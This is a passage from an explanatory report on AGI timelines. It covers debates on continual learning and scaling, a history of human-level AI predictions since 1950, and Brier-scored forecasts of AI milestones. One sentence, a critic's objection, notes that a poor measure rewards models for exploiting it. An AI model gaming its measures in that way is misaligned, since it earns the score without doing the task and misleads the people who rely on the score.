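By the end of 2025 he had become slightly more pessimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected companies to release early versions of continual learning in 2026 but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares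 its slides differently and the next task would differ too, so training a model separately for each would cost more than it saved. People are useful, in his view, because they can learn such tasks from a few examples and some spoken feedback.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also had a median of roughly 2032 in June 2025, for the point at which "things go crazy". He disagreed about the nature of the gap. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning also works this way, but current AI is worse at two parts of the process:

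- **Self-checking** means judging correctly whether one's own work succeeded, even while trying hard to get a good verdict.
- **Sample efficiency** is how much a learner gains from each example. It matters most when feedback is rare.

Greenblatt considers both gaps a matter of degree, and both are narrowing as AI improves. If he is right, ordinary progress could close them without a new principle or any single breakthrough.

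Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was what held AI back in most useful work. In software, agents at the time could not match an engineer who had three hours, usually because they got confused or handled long tasks badly. METR's time horizons have since risen well past three hours, although nobody has solved continual learning, so he was right, at least for programming, that other weaknesses mattered more.

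Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or as many as 1,700 lifetimes. An AI that needed only as much data and computing power as a person to learn the same things could therefore use existing data centres to become vastly better than any human. Greenblatt concludes that AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, by making up for its less efficient learning with more data and practice. This reply is weaker for strong AGI, which must also match people at jobs that produce little data to practise on.

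### Getting experience into the weights

A language model has two kinds of memory. Its weights, the numbers set during training, hold what it learned from trillions of words, and its context holds the current session. No pathway leads from the context to the weights, a condition that *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel doubts that a context long enough to hold months of work will be enough for models to learn this way. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. During training it kept only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. The detail in the context helps a model learn quickly from a few examples, but the storage grows with every token. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so six months of full-time work on video,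 about 1,000 hours, would fill about 320 terabytes. Newer designs need much less storage, but Patel still thinks lasting skill requires compression, because people remember the lessons of a working day and forget most of the details.

Updating the weights has the opposite drawback of needing huge amounts of data. The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model that keeps learning after its release, but it learns only which suggestions programmers accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day. A single employee's work provides far too little data for this kind of training.

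Patel describes two possible ways round the problem. One is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has worked through a long session teaches a copy that hasn't. The copy attempts the same problem, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's. The method doesn't need an answer that a program can check, and it corrects the copy at every token instead of giving a single reward at the end. But it can only pass on what the teacher learned in context.

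The other idea, which Patel calls "dreaming", is for a model to build a simulation of its job and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of games in its internal simulation. A company is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel calls this idea more speculative. In June 2026 he described how AI might learn at the end of 2027. It would work with someone for a week and, if they approved of the result, train the lessons into its weights.

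Measurements from 2026 show that such learning was still weak. Snorkel AI, which sells training data, describes a test called Continual Learning Bench that runs each system twice, once with memory kept between tasks and once without. The difference between the runs shows how much the system learned, separately from its initial ability. At launch, the best systems had a normalised gain of about 25%. Keeping earlier work in the context still beat more elaborate memory systems, one of which cost eight times as much and gained a third as much. AI systems can therefore learn from experience to some extent, but mostly by keeping earlier work in the context, the method that Patel expects to run out of room.

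Experts disagree about how hard the rest will be. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel in 2025 that the problem was serious, while Amodei claimed that Anthropic had some evidence to the contrary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build systems that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, is "totally curable". He also thinks language models make up only about a quarter of intelligence. The company has not yet built the trillion-parameter system it is aiming for, so the cure remains a founder's claim, made on a venture-capital firm's podcast.

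### Whether more training will be enough

AI companies are betting that practice on enough checkable tasks will produce general skill. Patel saw their spending on training environments, which taught models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, as evidence against human-level AI arriving soon. A system that learned like a person would learn these skills on the job, so he concluded that the companies did not expect to have one soon. The inference is weaker than it looks, as he partly admits, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately.

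In his June 2026 essay, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point, as they can with programming. Ordering from an online shop is easy to check but hard to practise at scale, because the shop will block a thousand bots. He thinks this is one reason AI was slow to master computer use. Engineers can build copies of websites, but nobody can replay an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times. If training on software does not carry over to such work, scaling up that training will leave large gaps in AI's abilities.

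Toby Ord doubts that companies can afford enough reinforcement learning. In a passage Patel quotes, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that the computing power used for this training would have to grow about a million-fold to give as big a boost as one new GPT generation. If the gains rise with the logarithm of computing power, a thousandfold increase would give half that boost. DeepSeek probably spent roughly $1 million on this training, so a thousandfold increase would cost $1 billion and a million-fold increase would cost $1 trillion.

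Ord worked from a few charts of early reasoning models. METR's time horizons have kept growing fast since then. Either reinforcement learning worked better than Ord expected, or the improvement came from other sources, such as larger models and better data. Companies don't publish the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

There is also some evidence that scaling has not taught models to learn from less data. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that training efficiency has shown little clear improvement for several years, and that models got better mainly because companies gave them more and better data. This would explain why AI can excel at tasks with plenty of examples but still need a person to show it how things are done in a particular office.

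This doubt is common among researchers. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover when AGI would arrive, how long the missing ideas would take to find, or whether AI would help find them, so someone in the 76% could still expect AGI in 2030. Companies also change their methods, as they did with the reasoning training behind o1, which came less than two years after GPT-4.

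In September 2026, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. He has proposed a different design, which learns a model of how the world behaves and uses it to plan. In 2024 he estimated that reaching human-level AI this way would take at least a decade, and probably much more, which puts his date after 2033. He has advised people to distrust anyone, himself included, who promises AGI within ten years.

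### How long a new method takes

The writer Yarrow Bouchard gave the most confident version of the argument in October 2025, putting the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. Bouchard's definition requires a system to learn from as few examples as a person does and to match people in reliability, originality and adapting to new problems. Bouchard argued that benchmarks cannot show these abilities, because developers choose tasks that language models can partly solve and a program can grade. Bouchard considered real work a better test and saw little effect there. One study of customer support had mixed results, and METR found that programmers took 19% longer with an AI assistant.

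Bouchard also named tasks that would expose the weakness of language models, such as playing a video game the model has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that test because it consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's tools for managing the context. Bouchard also pointed out that language models had made no new scientific discovery, but they have since solved open problems in mathematics.

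These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. They provide less evidence about continual learning, because a model can work out a game within a session and retain nothing of it the next day.

Bouchard's last step was to argue that even if someone discovered the right new method soon, it would not become working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees and would start from about even odds that seven years is enough. He accepts that language models won't become AGI, and his own median is somewhat later than 2032. But he points out that in 2018 there were only a paper or two on this kind of language model, and seven years later the models could pass almost any written exam. A new method would also start with far more chips, better software and more trained engineers.

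Bouchard answered with an example of a longer delay. Backpropagation, the procedure that nearly all neural networks use to learn, dates from 1970 but took about 41 years to produce a breakthrough in image recognition. Examples that differ this much can't support a narrow estimate. The delay depends heavily on where one starts counting and on whether the new method replaces existing models or adds to them. Reasoning training built on GPT-4 and took less than two years. Self-distillation would also add to existing models, whereas LeCun's design would replace them. Someone who expects continual learning to be added to existing models has little reason to allow more than six years for it.

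A figure below 0.1% also requires near-certainty about every route at once. Suppose scaling has a 10% chance of being enough by 2032, and, if it isn't, a new method has a 10% chance of arriving in time. The total is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%

Both chances must be below one in a thousand to get Bouchard's result. Strong doubts about scaling can justify a median well after 2032, but they don't rule out an earlier date.

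### Research and economic effects in 2026

The best evidence that AI still lacks some abilities comes from work that nobody can check automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. These are only two case studies, and stronger models have come out since, but the split between good engineering and poor research appears elsewhere.

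Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can complete very large programming projects with only moderately sophisticated supporting software. This result led its author to expect faster progress. But the finding applies to tasks that are easy to check, and the most impressive results are on tasks that need few new ideas.

A similar gap appears across the software industry. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. More code doesn't help much if people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. The study can't show whether the remaining work needs abilities that AI lacks or whether companies have been slow to reorganise. But it shows that lines of code are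 a poor measure of how close AI is to replacing a programmer, and it fits Naam's finding that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks.

Patel rejected the explanation that companies are slow to adopt AI. He argued that firms hire skilled immigrants and put them to work at once, and that an AI with the same abilities would be easier to take on because it could read all of a firm's files in minutes. He also said that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. That argument has weakened, because Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about a four-hundredth of $20 trillion. Patel had expected the industry to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, and at this rate it will get there much earlier.

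AI's effects on employment are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Bouchard's description of AI as almost useless in the economy no longer holds, but the data are still far from what one would expect if AI could learn any office job.

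### Patel changes his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

| When Patel gave the date | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | 2028 (even odds) |
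| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as quickly as a person | 2032 (even odds) |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | About 2031 to 2036 |
| November 2026 | AI matches the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| November 2026 | AI matches or beats the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |

The shift is larger than two years, because matching the best expert in every field is harder than learning a job as fast as an ordinary employee. So 2032 is no longer Patel's current estimate.

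Patel has not changed his mind about what is missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still considers current AI worse than people at almost everything and says it "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his view of who will solve the problem. In December 2025 he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. By November 2026 he accepted much of Kokotajlo's 2025 argument to him that AI would speed up the research itself.

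Patel's new argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels. Researchers can quickly check whether a change to a model lowers its prediction error on text it hasn't seen, and they don't need a theory of why the change works. Improvements also tend to carry over to other tasks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for translation but proved good at generating text and images too. An AI that is narrowly good at this research could therefore produce models that are generally better, including at learning. Patel expects such an AI to compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a year.

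Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. A poor measure rewards models for exploiting it, and nobody has a simple score for being a good colleague. Patel suggested alternatives, such as how quickly a model masters a new video game, or whether one trained only on pre-1700 texts could work out general relativity. These would test learning more directly than most current benchmarks, though a good score on a game wouldn't prove that a model could learn an editor's job.

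Patel also cites a study he funded of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and the data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. He takes this as good news for automation, since such work needs no expertise outside machine learning. But it also supports his earlier complaint that models have improved because of the data people give them, and it gives no evidence that automated researchers will find a way for models to learn from less data.

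Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, accepts the acceleration but doesn't draw Patel's conclusion from it. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to surpass people at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. He writes that this will make experiments much easier but won't change what kind of thing the models are. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit his view better than Patel's, because their agents did the engineering but failed at the research.

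Even a real shortage of data might only delay the acceleration. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that losing the store of human knowledge might make each step of progress take 50% longer, but that each step would still be faster than the one before. If the first of five steps takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all five take about 23 months, or 35 if each takes 50% longer. If every step instead needs an extra six months of experience in real jobs, the total rises from 23 months to 53, and faster research can't shorten those six months. The argument for a later date is therefore strongest where AI can learn only from slow events in the outside world.

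Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in late November, puts his median date for full automation at 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. But he also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

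## Predictions of human-level AI before 2016

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and it has not arrived by any of the dates that have passed so far. Sceptics often cite this record against dates such as 2032, although several famous predictions were more cautious than the versions people repeat. One of the main conclusions of the best-known study of these predictions also came from a misread spreadsheet.

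### The best-known dates

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing (1950) believed that "in about fifty years' time", or by about 2000, a computer could play well enough that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. In a 1952 radio discussion, described in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years", or 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system, which has to pass a similar test, is about 21 years before 2052.

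Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were bolder. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the printed version of a speech Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and computers would write music of "considerable aesthetic value". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote another ten-year prediction from the speech, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon and Newell gave no date for machines that could handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, saying only "in a visible future". The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

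In his most quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Online lists of failed predictions, such as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, date the sentence to a 1965 book and give the deadline as 1985. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to a 1960 essay, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The context softens Simon's economic forecast, but he still wrote that machines would be technically able to do all human work, and in 1980 they were nowhere near it.

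In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky may never have said this. He denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Another researcher in the article complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context, and its author got Turing's first name wrong. In 1967 Minsky had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction also failed, but it allowed perhaps 25 years instead of eight.

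The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his predictions over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would lead an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years, his central date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

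Predictions with specific dates then became rare. Muehlhauser later collected such predictions and found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

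The dates of two well-known predictions have not yet passed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. His co-founder Hassabis now names 2028 or 2029.

### The pessimists

Some predictions were too pessimistic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the RAND Corporation called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Armstrong, who studied old AI predictions, summarised it in a later talk as claiming that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. Dreyfus scorned the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess. He protested that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote.

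Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's report but found its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct. He notes, however, that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Dreyfus's claims have held up well only when read in that narrower sense. Bouchard's list of things language models could not do went out of date in a similar way, within about a year.

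In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, whose parts, like those of modern neural networks, did not each perform a simple function that a person could describe.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests that such caution was common. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or about 2022. If strong AGI arrives in the early 2030s, that forecast will have been about a decade too early. The answer choices were coarse, so some of that accuracy would be luck. Still, the survey covered about ten times as many people as the famous early quotations.

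Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that the failure of those predictions made researchers more careful. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task, but he found little sign that researchers expected them to lead to human-level AI soon. Senior researchers were already warning of an "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom. If he is right, the field was badly over-optimistic for less than twenty years and then mostly stopped giving dates. He calls his study non-systematic, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a forecast, so nobody knows what most early researchers believed.

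### The study of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) provided the main statistical support for the idea that AI is always twenty years away. It used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They were a small share of the predictions people had made in public. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 by 2018.

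Armstrong reduced each statement to one year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the 50% year if the predictor gave one. If someone predicted only a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range, with a midpoint 15 years away, or an end date 30 years away. Armstrong points out in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

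The study reported four results:

- **Experts disagreed widely.** Gaps of fifty years between their dates were common.
- **Dates clustered.** Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert".
- **Experts resembled non-experts.** The two groups' dates had almost the same distribution.
- **Failed predictions resembled the rest.** Fifteen deadlines had already passed, and those predictions had looked about as far ahead as the others.

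Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The third result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The study had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the predictor relied on an expert's intuition. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Sotala (2016), in a note with the same title, accepted the correction and said Grace had been able to find the error because the data were public.

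Grace and Armstrong sorted the predictors by field and found differences between the groups. The table combines Armstrong's new count with medians from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
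| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, with six futurists and six "others" since 2000. The difference also doesn't show that experts know more. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career working on it, which would produce the same early dates among AGI researchers.

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social networks might have produced quite different dates.

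In the cleaned data, predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far in the future. This could be because people were not learning much from events, but it could also happen without bias. Someone who gives human-level AI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year will always name a median date about 23 years away. The clustering of predictions around twenty years is therefore weak evidence of bias. Unlike later predictions, the six made before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which AI Impacts thinks is unlikely to be chance.

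### "They were always wrong"

As long as strong AGI has not arrived, every prediction of it whose deadline has passed must have been too early, however good the predictors were. A prediction that is too late can't be shown wrong until AGI arrives, so a list of expired deadlines would contain only early errors even if late errors were just as common. Some people argue that a prediction of 2032 will fail because predictions of human-level AI have always failed, but that premise is true only of predictions whose deadlines have passed.

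The same effect makes past predictions look shorter-term than they were, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups have. Ten-year predictions therefore make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with the rest doesn't account for this, so it can't show that recent predictions share the old ones' faults.

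New lists will have the same defect. *2025 in AI predictions* records Anthropic's expectation that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast can soon be checked, but a forecast of 2045 can't appear on a list of missed dates for almost two decades.

Inferring from past failed predictions that the next one will fail can be wrong, as it was in chess. In 1996 a sceptic could have listed expired predictions of a computer champion, starting with Simon and Newell's, and concluded that the next would fail too, but Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year.

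The full collection gives a more balanced picture than the expired predictions alone. The median date in the cleaned data is 2030 under Armstrong's coding method. AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037. If strong AGI arrives in 2032, slightly more than half of the predictions will have been too early by the first method, and more than half will have been too late by the second. The second method can make predictions seem later than they were, because people sometimes name a year well after the one in which they expect AI.

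AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that choosing forecasters from optimistic groups makes the median predicted date for human-level AI about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary public statements makes it earlier by less than another decade. Both estimates come from comparing groups of forecasters, because human-level AI had not arrived and the predicted dates could not be checked against it.

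It is also unclear how to apply these old predictions to a date six years away. AGI researchers' median was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. Adding 18 years to 2032 gives 2050. But if the predictions date from about 2010, the other researchers expected a wait 1.8 times as long, and multiplying a six-year wait by 1.8 gives a date of only late 2037. We can't determine from the old data which correction is better.

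The failure of the earliest predictions counts against the people who made them and their methods. But it is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be, because Simon, Minsky and Good were all forecasting the same event and all believed that general intelligence would turn out to be fairly simple.

### How forecasts of 2032 compare

Predictions made before 2016 show that most individual dates deserve little trust. If two people's dates are 50 years apart, at least one is wrong by 25 years or more. Forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by decades, even when they define human-level AI similarly.

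Expertise helps less in predicting human-level AI than in many fields. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when their task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, get a result every day. Human-level AI has not yet arrived, so nobody has had practice at predicting it. This applies to forecasts for 2032 as well as to Good's.

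Forecasts have improved most in their evidence. Good introduced his date of 1978 with "for what it is worth", and Simon described his analysis of future jobs as "armchair". Moravec had a measured trend, but it tracked the speed of computers, which doesn't show whether anyone knows how to program them. Supercomputers passed his estimate of the brain's power in the early 2000s, but AI remained far from human level. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index measure what AI systems can do, so forecasters no longer have to assume that ability will follow from hardware.

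Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to guess where it reaches human level. Moravec guessed how many operations a brain performs, and Kokotajlo guesses the time horizon an automated coder needs, meaning how long a task it must be able to complete. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, a tenfold error in Moravec's guess moves the date by five to seven years. A tenfold error in the necessary time horizon moves it by only one to two years, provided the horizon keeps doubling as fast as it has so far.

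Many 2032 forecasts may share a fault with Moravec's, which can be explained using Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight". People can predict fairly well how long a large amount of known work, or grind, will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will have the insight to prove a famous conjecture. A trend is a good guide to human-level AI only if the remaining work is mostly grind. Todd's four drivers are largely grind, while continual learning may need a new idea. If it does, the date is less certain than a smooth curve suggests, because the idea could come next year or in twenty years.

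Current forecasters also revise their dates more readily. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at very roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 in December 2022. Revisions this large can mean that a forecaster is following the evidence or that the original date was based on little evidence. Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about 52 years to about five, which doesn't fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Forecasters have also begun to predict nearer milestones, such as benchmark scores a year ahead, which gives them feedback that Simon and Good never had.

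## Scored forecasts of AI progress since 2016

Nobody can score a forecast of strong AGI until it arrives. But since 2016, forecasters have predicted dozens of nearer milestones, such as an AI that wins a major poker tournament or reaches a given score on a set of maths problems, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The results show whether the people who give dates for AGI tend to expect progress too early or too late. These results also avoid the bias in lists of expired AGI predictions, because a milestone can arrive before or after its predicted date.

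The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% can score in two ways:

- The event happens: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- The event doesn't happen: (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a higher score is worse than admitting ignorance.

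### The 2016 survey of researchers

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, machine-learning researchers gave dates for 32 narrow tasks as well as for human-level AI. For each task, they gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI had publicly accomplished by February 2023 and counted 10, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the researchers' median answers implied about 9.

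Those answers had a Brier score of 0.21. When Levermore moved every date 1.5 times further away, the score worsened to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary). When he instead moved every date 1.5 times closer, it worsened to 0.29. By this test, the researchers as a group were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the overall pace.

He rounded each probability down to the nearest figure the researchers had given, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. Applying this rule to his table of results reproduces the score.

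| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Accomplished by 2023 | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| **Total** | **32** | **10** | **6.80** |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21 for the original dates. The same rule gives 0.24 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones, so the original dates still do best, but by a smaller margin than in Levermore's figures.

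Most of the error comes from six tasks that AI accomplished but the researchers had thought unlikely so soon. Four of the six involved writing: producing good Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that nobody had answered before, and explaining moves in a game. The four tasks that the researchers had thought likely but AI had not accomplished were winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. The researchers had underestimated progress in language and overestimated progress in games and robotics, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

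A score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than the 0.22 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 25% chance. The researchers had a good idea of how many tasks would be achieved, but only some idea of which ones.

Two of Levermore's choices could have changed the result. He had to judge whether AI had reached each milestone. For example, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he ruled that AI could not yet earn high marks for a high-school essay. He also scored only one form of the question. Researchers said it would take ten years for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to write a top-forty song, but they put the chance at 27.5% when asked how likely it was within ten years. Scoring the second form would have made the researchers look more pessimistic.

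### Superforecasters, experts and the public

Levermore's check ended just as language models began to improve fastest. Forecasts made after 2020 did worse, and nearly always in the same direction.

From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems, fell in the far tail of their predictions. The superforecasters were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how often things happened. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

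The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. They made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

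| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50%. Both groups averaged well below that. But all four outcomes depended on the sudden improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate surprises.

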